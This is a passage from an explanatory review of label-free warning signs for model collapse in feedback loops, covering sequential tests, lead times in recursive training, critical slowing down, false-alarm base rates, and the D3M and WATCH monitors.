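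In the betting game against a 25 percent error rate, restarting makes a collapse much faster to detect. Every wrong answer multiplies the money by 2.5, so after a total collapse, when every answer is wrong, a new test with δ = 1/100,000 fires in about 13 steps. A single game that started at launch would have lost nearly all its money before the collapse. After 1,000 healthy steps, it would typically need more than 400 wrong answers in a row to reach 20.

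Restarting can even preserve a limit on the chance of ever firing. The operator gives the test that starts at step *i* a share of 6/(π²*i*²) of a 5 percent budget, as in the daily tests above. Later tests must accumulate more money before they fire, but the money grows exponentially, so the delay increases only slowly.

| Rule | Delay after a collapse at step 1,000 | At step 10,000 | Limit on false alarms |
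|---|---|---|---|
| Average since launch, ignoring the bound's width | 67 | 667 | None without the bound |
| Last 200 cases | 13 | 13 | None |
| New test at every step, same δ | 13 | 13 | At least 100,000 steps on average before one |
| New test at every step, shrinking budget | 19 | 24 | At most a 5 percent chance of ever having one |

These delays assume that every answer after the collapse is wrong, and smaller increases in error take longer to detect. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, find the same pattern in the expected delay of a method that compares a confidence sequence running forward from launch with one running backward from the present.

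Schirmer and colleagues suggest average-run-length control as future work, for uses where a late alarm does much more harm than a false one. Without labels, starting a new test at every step would make their assumption harder to satisfy. The assumption currently has to hold only on average since launch, so a short burst of false flags has little effect. With restarts, it would also have to hold over every recent stretch, and a burst of unusual but correctly classified pictures could set off the alarm.

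## How far ahead of failure the signs appear

Lead time depends on both the alarm threshold and the limit that defines visible failure. If the warning sign and the measure of failure both change gradually, a more sensitive alarm or a looser failure limit lengthens the lead time without any change in the system. A negative lead time means that the alarm came after the failure. Runs in which the alarm never fires have no lead time, and leaving them out of an average makes the sign look better than it is.

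The operator also needs time to act. If the operator retrains the model every month and needs six weeks to collect fresh human-written text, a warning one generation before failure comes too late.

### Five runs on short stories

In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) measured lead times by repeatedly retraining a small language model on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories. The first model learned only from real stories. Model-written text made up 25, 50 and 75 percent of the training data in the next three generations and 100 percent from generation 4 on. After each generation, Zhang measured the average prediction entropy on an anchor set of 2,000 prompts.

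The alarm fired when this entropy fell below half its starting value. When entropy alone was ambiguous, Zhang also considered how far the model's internal representations had moved since the previous generation, and used the earlier of the two dates. Failure meant that perplexity on real text rose above five times its lowest value so far and stayed above that limit.

Over five runs, the median alarm came at generation 4, the median failure came at generation 6, and the median lead was two generations. Zhang reports that the alarm came first in all five runs, but this is inconsistent with the published quartiles, which are generations 4 and 6 for the alarm and 6 and 6 for the failure. With five runs, the quartiles are usually the second-lowest and fourth-lowest values. If so, two alarms came at generation 6 or later and at most one run failed after generation 6, so at least one run had no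 lead.

The median alarm also came in the same generation that the schedule removed the last real text, so anyone who knew the schedule could have expected trouble then without measuring entropy. The failure rule works only in hindsight, because nobody can tell at generation 6 whether perplexity will recover by generation 9.

### One run, several lead times

Zhang repeated the experiment with GPT-2, an older language model with 124 million parameters, on text from Wikipedia. These results include the values for every generation, so readers can try other thresholds.

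| Generation | Anchor entropy (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 74.7 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 102.5 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 |

The alarm threshold, half the starting entropy, is 1.74 nats, and the alarm fires at generation 4. By then, perplexity is 2.2 times its minimum of 23.0. It passes five times the minimum, or 115, at generation 7. This gives a lead of three generations by Zhang's definition of failure, but an operator who considered a doubling of perplexity a failure would have had no lead.

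Zhang also ran two versions of the loop that did not collapse. One mixed in 10 percent real text, and the other reduced the share of model-written text whenever entropy fell. The next table shows how four alarm thresholds would have performed.

| Alarm when entropy falls below | Lead, failure at 2× | Lead, failure at 3× | Lead, failure at 5× | Also fires in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of its start | 2 | 3 | 5 | Both stable runs |
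| 50% | 0 | 1 | 3 | The run with 10% real text |
| 40% | 0 | 1 | 3 | Neither |
| 33% | −1 | 0 | 2 | Neither |

In the run with 10 percent real text, the 50 percent rule fires at generation 2, two generations earlier than in the run that collapsed. Perplexity in the 10 percent run stayed between 27.8 and 34.0, and entropy later recovered to 2.21 nats. The 40 percent rule was chosen after the results of these three runs were known, which is the only reason it looks best here.

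### What the extra generations are worth

An early alarm is useful if a model is easier to repair early than late. To test this, Zhang took the models from generations 2, 4, 6 and 8 of one TinyStories run and trained them further on model-written text with a little real text mixed in. The table shows their perplexity on real text afterward.

| Starting model | 0.5% real text, 400 steps | 2% real text, 800 steps | 10% real text, 1,600 steps |
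|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 2 | 63.9 | 51.3 | 41.4 |
| Generation 4 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 36.9 |
| Generation 6 | 92.0 | 53.5 | 37.6 |
| Generation 8 | 123.9 | 61.3 | 38.8 |

With the smallest repair, the later models did much worse. But generation 4 recovered better than generation 2 under all three budgets, so in this run the ability to recover had not begun to decline by the median date of the alarm. With the largest repair, it mattered little which generation the repair started at. These results come from a single run, and even the largest repair used 90 percent model-written text, which may have limited every model's recovery.

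Using entropy to control the loop prevented collapse. Zhang's controller multiplied the planned share of model-written text by the square of the ratio between the previous generation's entropy and its starting value, with a minimum factor of 0.2. If entropy had fallen to 70 percent of its starting value, the factor would be 0.49. In the TinyStories runs, final perplexity averaged 11.9 with the controller, 11.6 with a randomly shuffled schedule, and 10.9 with a constant share of 27 percent, which was the controller's average. Zhang fairly points out that nobody would know the right constant in advance, but the experiment doesn't show that reacting to the warning sign was better than simply using less model-written text.

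### Critical slowing down

Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) explain in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* that many systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, a threshold past which they shift to a different state. This effect, called critical slowing down, is another kind of warning. The theory grew out of work on ecosystems, climate and other systems that can change suddenly.

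In one example, a quantity *x* changes at the rate *c*(*x* − *a*)(*x* − *b*), where *a* is smaller than *b*. The quantity is stable at *a* and returns there from any starting point below *b*. A small disturbance from *a* dies away at the rate *c*(*b* − *a*). With *c* = 1, half of the disturbance is gone after 0.69 time units when *b* − *a* is 1, and after 6.9 when *b* − *a* is 0.1. The recovery rate falls to zero when *a* and *b* meet.

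Operators can rarely watch a single disturbance die away, but the same slowing affects ordinary fluctuations. In a first-order autoregression, each deviation from the normal level is a fixed fraction φ of the previous one plus random noise:

*y*ₙ₊₁ = φ*y*ₙ + σ*e*ₙ

Here *e*ₙ is random with a variance of 1. In a steady state, the variance *V* satisfies *V* = φ²*V* + σ², so *V* = σ²/(1 − φ²). Raising φ from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the variance from 1.33 to 5.26 times the noise variance, because old disturbances fade more slowly and add to new ones. The correlation between successive values, which equals φ, rises too. This variance measures how much one quantity, such as the weekly share of "deer", fluctuates over time. It can rise while a model's outputs become less varied.

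In Hardt's watch-time model, φ is β, the factor by which each retraining multiplies a prediction error. The noise test by Wager and colleagues estimates this factor from a deliberate disturbance. Scheffer and colleagues consider this approach the most straightforward way to measure how close a system is to its threshold. Because the test compares thousands of items, one retraining can be enough to estimate β.

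Estimating φ from natural fluctuations takes much longer. The standard error is about √((1 − φ²)/*n*), which is 0.27 for ten observections when φ is 0.5. That is too imprecise to distinguish 0.5 from 0.9 reliably. A developer who retrains every month gets only twelve observations a year.

The theory also requires that the system approach the threshold gradually. Scheffer and colleagues note that a sudden external change or a rare extreme event can cause a shift with no warning. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, argue that no early warning exists when chance alone causes the shift. Losing every lynx report because of one unlucky sample seems to be an example.

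### Beehives and the problem of studying only failures

A field test on honey bees shows that the theory can describe a system correctly and still give poor warnings. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) analyzed three mathematical models of a colony that all slow down as the death rate of foraging bees approaches a critical value. In simulations of one model, a year of data never showed a lasting, statistically significant rise in variance or autocorrelation. With 10,000 days of data, the signals became significant after about 1,600 days.

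They then examined temperature records from ten real hives, five of which were infested with mites and collapsed. For each sign, they calculated how often a collapsing hive showed a stronger trend than a surviving one, where guessing would give 50 percent. With daily averages, rising variance scored 32 percent and rising autocorrelation 48 percent. With readings every 20 minutes, they scored 53 and 38 percent. A falling mean temperature did slightly better, at 57 percent with daily averages and 66 percent with the more frequent readings. These figures are imprecise because there were only 25 possible pairs of collapsing and surviving hives.

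The same records show why a lead time measured only in failing systems can mislead. Proverbio and colleagues set an alert to go off when the mean temperature had fallen steadily enough for five days in a row. The exact dates of collapse are unknown, but each record has a change point at which the temperature pattern shifted. With the 20-minute readings, all ten hives set off the alert, at a median of 23 days before that point in the five infested hives and 19 days before it in the five healthy ones.

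*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) describes a related selection bias. Among systems that differ only by chance, those that collapse are more likely to show rising variance and autocorrelation beforehand, so anyone who examines only the collapses may wrongly conclude that the signs predicted them. All of Zhang's unregulated TinyStories runs collapsed, so the two-generation lead may reflect the same bias.

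### The claim that collapse comes without warning

Truong and Truong (2025), in *Entropy Collapse*, argue that monitoring entropy cannot give advance notice in a large class of self-reinforcing systems, including models trained on their own output. In their model, a system has one probability distribution *P* over *N* possible answers. Each round sharpens the distribution by raising every probability to the power *a*, then mixes in a share *r* of fresh data spread evenly over all answers:

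*P*ₜ₊₁(*s*) = (1 − *r*) *P*ₜ(*s*)^*a* / Σ *P*ₜ(*s*′)^*a* + *r*/*N*

Sampling from a language model at temperature *T* corresponds to *a* = 1/*T*, so a temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution. An even spread of answers is stable only while *a*(1 − *r*) is below 1, where *r* is the fraction of fresh data. At a temperature of 0.8, for example, more than 20 percent of the data must be fresh. With 50 answers and 0.3 percent fresh data, the entropy the system settles at drops from 3.91 to 1.18 nats as *a* passes the threshold. Truong and Truong conclude that critical slowing down does not apply, because the drop is abrupt and the variance and recovery time "remain finite" up to the threshold.

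Their own threshold formula suggests the opposite. It is derived from how each round multiplies a small departure from an even spread by *a*(1 − *r*), a factor that plays the same role as φ in the autoregression. With 0.3 percent fresh data, this factor is 0.50 when *a* is 0.5, 0.90 when *a* is 0.9, and 0.997 when *a* is 1. Small random disturbances would then have a variance of about 1.3, 5 and 167 times the noise variance, which is finite in each case but rises steeply as *a* approaches 1. An abrupt drop does not rule out slowing down either, since the main example in Scheffer and colleagues' work is also an abrupt shift.

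The practical conclusion may still be right for many loops, because they never approach the threshold gradually. If a developer lowers the sampling temperature from 1.1 to 0.8 in one release, with little fresh data, the loop crosses the threshold in a single step. Zhang generated the TinyStories text at a temperature of 0.7. If Truong and Truong's model applied to those runs, the factor would have been 0.36, 0.71, 1.07 and 1.43 in generations 1 to 4, so the loop would have crossed the threshold after two generations, far too few to estimate a variance. These figures are rough, because words in real stories are not evenly distributed.

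That assumption of evenly spread fresh data matters, as does the use of a single distribution with no inputs and a fixed amount of sharpening. A real model already favors some answers when healthy, and its behavior can vary with the kind of input. Truong and Truong also trained a small network with a 50-word vocabulary and found a large drop in entropy at a threshold about 15 percent higher than predicted. Those experiments support the abrupt drop but do not test whether fluctuations grow beforehand.

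Even when there is no slowing down beforehand, falling entropy can give some warning, because the collapse takes several rounds. Suppose *a* is 1.2, fresh data make up 0.3 percent, and one of the 50 answers starts with 2.5 percent of the probability, slightly more than the others. Applying the formula round by round gives an entropy of 3.91 nats at the start, 3.87 after ten rounds, 3.66 after 13, 2.44 after 16 and 1.62 after 17. If failure means that one answer exceeds half of all outputs, it happens in round 16. An alarm set for a 5 percent fall in entropy goes off in round 13, three rounds before failure, and one set for a 50 percent fall goes off in round 17, one round too late.

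The process is slower closer to the threshold, and with *a* at 1.05 the same collapse takes roughly four times as many rounds. But a 5 percent fall is a very sensitive trigger, and it may go off while a model is improving. In Zhang's GPT-2 run with the entropy controller, entropy fell by 29 percent while perplexity improved from 30.9 to 21.0.

### Lead times by loop

The largest test of warning signs has been on recommenders, though only with old data. Mullett (2026), in *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control*, replayed the film ratings of 40,339 people through a simple recommender and tried 105 settings of standard detectors, including ones based on variance and autocorrelation. No setting met the requirement of raising false alarms for between 3 and 7 percent of the users whose recommendations did not collapse. The closest had a false-alarm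 rate of 1.4 percent but caught only 11 percent of the collapses, so there was no useful lead time to measure.

| Loop | Measured lead | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier adapting to each batch | None found | Outputs can collapse to one label within a few steps |
| Classifier retrained on its own labels | No figure | In Zhang's 25-generation test on small images, entropy fell before accuracy |
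| Language model retrained on its own text | 0 to 3 generations | Zhang's GPT-2 run, with failure set at 2 to 5 times the lowest perplexity |
| Image generator retrained on its own images | No alarm tested | Zhang and colleagues forecast the risk for bags six rounds ahead |
| Language model rewarded for agreement | None found without labels | The accuracy of majority answers fell before performance did |
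| Recommender | None at 3 to 7 percent false alarms | Mullett's replay of film ratings |

"None found" does not mean that no one has measured a lead. The range for language models may also overstate the lead. Mullett read the perplexity values off Shumailov and colleagues' graphs and found that most of the rise happened within a single generation. In that case, a check between generations would have come too late unless the developer tested the new model before releasing it.

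The same lead in generations can also leave different amounts of time to respond. Two generations would last ten hours at Cursor's fastest pace of updating Composer, and a year for a model retrained every six months.

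## How often the signs fire without a collapse

A sign that appears before every collapse is still a poor alarm if it appears just as often in healthy systems. Most of the signs respond to changes in the incoming data as well as in the model, and some respond when the model improves. The table lists harmless changes that can trigger them. Its entries come from the signs' formulas because measured false-alarm rates for these changes are hard to find.

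| Harmless change | Signs that fire | Why | Reassuring check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal class mix, such as a herd moving into the valley | Share of the most common answer, class concentration | The answers follow the animals | Answers on the anchor set have not changed |
| Easier inputs, such as fog lifting | Falling prediction entropy | The model is rightly more confident about clear pictures | Entropy on the anchor set has not changed |
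| Harder inputs, with the error still within tolerance | Rising entropy, more uncertain predictions | The model is rightly less confident | The confidence gap has not widened |
| New user group | Tests for a shift in the inputs or outputs | The newcomers differ from the people in the launch data | Audited accuracy holds |
| Users asking for a fixed format | Falling word variety and embedding diversity | Users want similar texts | Variety on anchor prompts has not changed |
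| Real learning | Falling entropy, rising majority share | A better model is more confident | Audited accuracy holds or rises |

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, give the example of a hospital where a model predicts sepsis. If more young adults come in, a test that tracks patients' ages will fire. But the training data contain plenty of young adults, and their risk is low and easy to predict, so the model has not become less reliable. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) similarly argues that tests that check one input feature at a time can be too sensitive because they ignore the model's performance.

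An operator can avoid some of these alarms with a better baseline. If deer arrive every October, the operator can compare this October's share of "deer" with last October's instead of September's. This requires at least a year of records, and it hides any drift that was already under way last October.

Some false alarms occur because the model is really learning. Neither a better baseline nor an ordinary anchor set removes these, so the operator still needs labels, or anchors on which a good model should be unsure.

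### Most alarms are false when collapse is rare

Suppose an operator checks many systems every week, and one check in 200 precedes a collapse. A detector fires on 90 percent of those checks and on 5 percent of the rest. Of 20,000 checks, 100 precede a collapse, and the detector fires on 90 of them. It also fires on 995 of the other 19,900. Only 90 of the 1,085 alarms, or about 8 percent, precede a collapse.

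In general, let π be the share of periods that precede a collapse, *s* the share of those periods in which the alarm fires, and *f* the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is

π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*)

Catching every collapse would raise the share of alarms that are correct only from 8 to 9 percent, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5 percent would raise it to 47 percent. When collapse is rare, a developer therefore gains much more by removing false alarms than by catching the last few collapses.

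The absence of an alarm is more informative than an alarm. A week without an alarm lowers the chance that a collapse is coming from 0.5 percent to about 0.05 percent.

### Two signs from the same model

Acting only when two signs fire together can reduce false alarms. Suppose the wildlife camera has one alarm for the share of the most common answer and another for low entropy, each with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. If the alarms were independent and each still caught 90 percent of collapses, both would fire in only 0.25 percent of healthy weeks and before 81 percent of collapses, and 62 percent of the joint alarms would be real.

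But a herd of easily recognized deer sets off both alarms at once. If herds account for four of the five percentage points in each alarm's false alarm rate, both alarms fire in at least 4 percent of healthy weeks, 16 times the 0.25 percent expected if they were independent. Even if both always fire before a collapse, only about 10 percent of joint alarms precede one, barely more than for a single alarm.

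For two signs with the same false-alarm rate *f*, the chance that both fire in a healthy period is

*f*² + ρ*f*(1 − *f*)

where ρ is the correlation between their false alarms. In the herd example, ρ is about 0.8. Even a correlation of 0.2 would give 1.2 percent, almost five times the product of the two rates.

A second sign helps more if different events trigger it. The herd doesn't change the pictures in an anchor set, so entropy measured there complements the share of the most common answer better than entropy on live traffic does. The herd can still affect anchor-set entropy indirectly, because a model that adapts to a valley full of deer may also become more confident about the deer in the anchor set. An audit by a biologist who doesn't see the model's answers shares fewer causes of error with either sign.

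### What a study of failures leaves out

A researcher who examines only collapsed systems can estimate how often a sign appears before a collapse but not how often it appears without one. The table shows why the second rate matters. In every row, the alarm catches 90 percent of collapses, and one week in 200 precedes a collapse.

| False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 47% |
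| 5% | 8% |
| 50% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 0.5% |

In the last row the alarm is worthless, because 0.5 percent of all weeks precede a collapse anyway. A study of collapses alone would report the same 90 percent success in all four cases. Boettiger and Hastings named their 2012 article on warning signs after a similar confusion, the prosecutor's fallacy, which is treating the chance that an innocent person would match the evidence as the chance that a person who matches it is innocent.

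A small example shows the selection bias that their article describes. Suppose the camera's share of "dog" starts at 30 percent and moves up or down by 5 points each week on the toss of a coin, with no feedback. A run fails if the share reaches 50 percent within six weeks. Of the 64 equally likely sequences of moves, eight fail. In all eight, the share rises at least three times in the first four weeks, and the third rise comes before the failure. Only 12 of the other 56 sequences have at least three rises in those weeks.

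The upward trend before each failure has some predictive value because it brings the share closer to the limit. Of the 20 sequences that show the trend, 40 percent fail, compared with 12.5 percent of all sequences. But the trend is not evidence of self-reinforcing drift, because the next move is still a coin toss.

### A benchmark with a fixed allowance of false alarms

Mullett's single-author preprint avoids this bias by including cases that did not collapse. A detector can always catch more collapses by firing more often, so Mullett fixed the false-alarm band at 3 to 7 percent in advance. Mullett tested detectors on replayed film ratings and on stock-market records, and none qualified on either.

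The market records cover six US-listed securities during two crises, the volatility crash of February 2018 and the trading halts of March 2020. Mullett cut them into two-hour segments, 16 from the crises and 38 controls from other days, some of which were also turbulent. The table shows two of the detectors at the settings that came closest to qualifying while still raising some alarms. The first detects rising correlation between successive values, and the second, permutation entropy, measures how varied the ups and downs are.

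| Detector | Alarms in control segments | Alarms in crisis segments |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between successive values | 5 of 38 (13%) | 1 of 16 (6%) |
| Permutation entropy | 14 of 38 (37%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |

Both signs fired more often in the controls than in the crises, so an alarm, taken at face value, was slight evidence that no crisis was under way. The difference could easily be due to chance, because the 16 crisis segments come from only two events.

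The market test was also very hard to pass. With 38 controls, one false alarm is a rate of 2.6 percent, two is 5.3 and three is 7.9, so only a detector with exactly two could qualify. If the controls were independent, a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 5 percent would raise exactly two false alarms only about 28 percent of the time. When Mullett used one-hour segments, the correlation detector's false-alarm rate was 8 percent, which would have fallen within a slightly wider band. Mullett treats the film ratings, with 4,755 controls, as the decisive case.

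The closest setting there used matrix profile, a method that compares each stretch of a record with the most similar stretch elsewhere. It caught 11 percent of collapses with 1.4 percent false alarms, and it failed because its false alarm rate was below the allowed band. A strict band makes detectors easier to compare, but an operator would be unlikely to reject a detector for raising too few false alarms if it caught enough collapses.

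The mix of cases is also unlike that of a deployed system, because 35,584 of the 40,339 users (88 percent) count as collapses. About 98 percent of the matrix-profile alarms were therefore correct, but flagging users at random would have been correct 88 percent of the time. If only one user in 200 collapsed, the same detection and false-alarm rates would make only 4 percent of the alarms correct.

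"Collapse" is also used in an unusual sense here, to mean that the simulated recommender failed to find films the user later rated highly, whether or not its recommendations had become less varied. The replay used old ratings, so no recommendation could change what anyone watched. Mullett has not yet run the comparisons with random or popularity-based recommenders that would show whether the feedback loop matters.

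Mullett's own detector, Loopzero, combines three signs: how much disturbances grow, how strongly recent states persist, and how varied the system's behavior is. At the setting chosen in advance, it fires when the first two are above the 95th percentile of the controls and the third is below the 5th percentile, for three windows in a row. It never fired on either dataset. This is unsurprising, because if the signs were independent, only one healthy window in 8,000 would meet all three conditions.

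With looser settings that put all the thresholds at the median, Loopzero fired in nine of the 38 market controls and three of the 16 crisis segments, the same counts as the correlation detector at one of its settings. On the film ratings, it fired for 0.23 percent of controls and 7.5 percent of collapses. If one case in 200 were a collapse, about 14 percent of such alarms would be real, a higher share than for the detector that catches 90 percent of collapses and fires for 5 percent of controls. But this result is exploratory, and the thresholds came from the same controls used to measure the false-alarm rate.

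The three signs also differed little between collapsing and healthy users. After 50 steps of the replay, the largest difference was in diversity, which was 0.17 standard deviations lower in users who later collapsed. If both groups followed normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that flagged 5 percent of healthy users would flag only 7 percent of collapsing ones.

Even these small differences depended on the length of the replay. With 40 steps, disturbances grew less in collapsing cases than in healthy ones, the opposite of the prediction. With 60 steps, they grew more in collapsing cases, but the other two differences could no longer be distinguished from zero. The preprint reports the detector's failure plainly, even though Mullett founded a company that has applied for a patent on related monitoring methods.

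### Disagreement between plausible models

Some newer monitors are designed not to fire on harmless shifts. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes one that uses disagreement between models that fit the same training data. When these models give the same answers on new inputs, the training data are probably enough to determine those answers, but when their answers differ, the deployed model's output may be only a guess.

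The D3M method learns a probability distribution over the scores in the model's last layer. For each batch of inputs, it draws many alternative sets of answers from this distribution, measures how often each set differs from the deployed model's answers, and keeps the highest rate. Before deployment, it does the same with many batches of ordinary data. The alarm fires when the rate for a live batch is in the top 10 percent of those earlier rates. For example, if that cutoff is 5 differences in 20 cases, a live batch with 9 differences sets off the alarm.

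The table shows how often D3M detected three shifts that are known to reduce accuracy.

| Shift | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-disease records from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| A newly collected set of small photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue images from other hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

Detectron, which raised many false alarms in Amoukou and colleagues' tests, detected 82, 83 and 96 percent of these shifts with 50 cases. D3M takes fewer resources to run because it needs neither the training data nor any retraining, but its results were less consistent. On the heart-disease records, its detection rate with 50 cases had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs.

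Nguyen and colleagues kept D3M's false-alarm rate below 10 percent in these tests, but that limit applies only to unchanged data, not to harmless shifts. To test a harmless shift, they used hospital records from before 2018 to train a model that predicts death within 14 days, then tested it on records from each later half-year. The model's performance barely fell over that period, and D3M had a low false-alarm rate compared with the other detectors.

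Even the good result on tissue images would give an operator mostly false alarms. If one batch in 200 were harmful, then with a detection rate of 93 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, only about 4 percent of alarms would be real.

The method's theoretical guarantee covers an idealized version and assumes that the right answer for a given input never changes. It also depends on how flexible the alternative models are. If they are very flexible, some will fit the training data but disagree almost everywhere else, so nearly every shift looks harmful.

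D3M monitors a fixed model and might miss a collapse in one that keeps learning. It samples its alternative answers from the model's own probabilities, so a camera that labels every picture "dog" with 98 percent confidence would probably produce few disagreements.

### Allowing for a new mix of inputs

WATCH, the method of Prinster and colleagues, needs true labels but can adjust for a new mix of inputs. It gives each new case a p-value, which is the share of labeled calibration cases on which the model made a larger error than on the new case. If nothing has changed, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a betting game like the one for entropy gains nothing on average.

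Suppose half the calibration patients are young, with small errors, and half are old, with larger errors. Young patients then get p-values above 0.5, and old patients get p-values below it. If young patients rise to 80 percent of admissions, so does the share of p-values above 0.5. A bet that multiplies the money by 1 + (*p* − 0.5) for each patient would typically turn one unit into 20 after about 27 patients, even though the average error has fallen.

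WATCH corrects for this by giving each calibration case the weight

*w*(*x*) = *g*(*x*)/*f*(*x*)

where *f* is how common inputs like *x* were before and *g* is how common they are now. Young patients get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and old patients 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The young now account for 80 percent of the total weight, so their p-values range from 0.2 to 1 and those of the old from 0 to 0.2. The p-values are evenly spread again, and the bet stops winning.

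The limit on false alarms holds only if the weights are accurate, and in practice WATCH has to estimate them. A second betting game monitors the inputs alone. When it detects a change, WATCH trains a classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones and uses it to compute the weights. If the new patients are much older than any in the calibration data, no weighting can correct for the difference, and the alarm should fire.

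Prinster and colleagues compared a weighted and an unweighted test on data from a medical spending survey, with a harmless shift after the 500th of 3,000 cases. The model's prediction intervals still contained the right answer at least 90 percent of the time, as intended. The unweighted test's average result over 200 runs crossed its alarm threshold, while the weighted test's average did not. These averages don't show how many individual runs raised a false alarm.

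Allowing for the harmless shift barely slowed the detection of harmful ones. When the relation between inputs and answers changed in the survey data, the weighted test fired after an average of 116 cases and the unweighted test after 115. Across three datasets, the weighted test took between 116 and 190 cases, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's test took between 537 and 803. Both of these tests limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1 percent.

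Part of this advantage comes from testing a different claim. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test fires only when the average error has risen, while WATCH responds to any change in the errors that the new mix of inputs doesn't explain. This would be a drawback of WATCH for a system that keeps learning, because it could raise an alarm when the model had improved. If real learning makes the errors smaller, the p-values rise as they did with the young patients, and no change in the inputs explains the rise.

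### What a false alarm costs

Whether an 8 percent share of real alarms is acceptable depends on what the operator does in response. If acting costs *C* and acting in time on a real alarm prevents damage worth *B*, acting is worthwhile on average when the share of real alarms exceeds *C*/*B*. At that share, the action must cost less than 8 percent of the damage it prevents.

Resetting a classifier that adapts to each batch can easily meet this condition. The software does it automatically, and a needless reset may even help if the inputs have just changed. But Lim and colleagues found that accuracy dropped substantially after each of RDumb's full resets and took a long time to recover.

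Their own method limits this loss by making the reset proportional to the warning sign. It tracks how concentrated the average prediction for each batch is and triggers a reset when this concentration, *K*, exceeds its running average, *K̄*. The share of layers it resets, starting with those nearest the output, is

*r* = *r*₀ + λ(*K* − *K̄*)

where *r*₀ is the minimum share and λ sets how quickly the share grows. In a network with 15 layers, a share of one half means resetting the last eight. A herd of deer could trigger the rule, but if concentration rises only slightly, most of the network keeps what it has learned.

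Taking a model offline costs much more. Schirmer and colleagues note that a false alarm can lead to significant, avoidable retraining costs because modern models are so large. If a shutdown costs half as much as the damage it prevents, at least half the alarms must be real for shutting down to be worthwhile. If the detector catches 90 percent of collapses and one week in 200 precedes a collapse, its false-alarm rate must be below 0.45 percent, or about one false alarm every four years of weekly checks.

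An operator who can't achieve this could respond to an alarm with a labeled audit and shut the model down only if the audit confirms a problem. The 250-label audit described earlier detects a five-point fall in accuracy 80 percent of the time and has a 5 percent false-alarm rate. It would confirm 72 of the 90 real alarms in the earlier example and about 50 of the 995 false ones, so about 59 percent of confirmed alarms would be real. Each system would need about three audits a year instead of 52.

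These figures apply to cases where accuracy has already fallen by the time of the audit. If a sign fires well ahead of failure, the first audit may find nothing wrong, so the operator should repeat the audit over the following weeks before dismissing the alarm.
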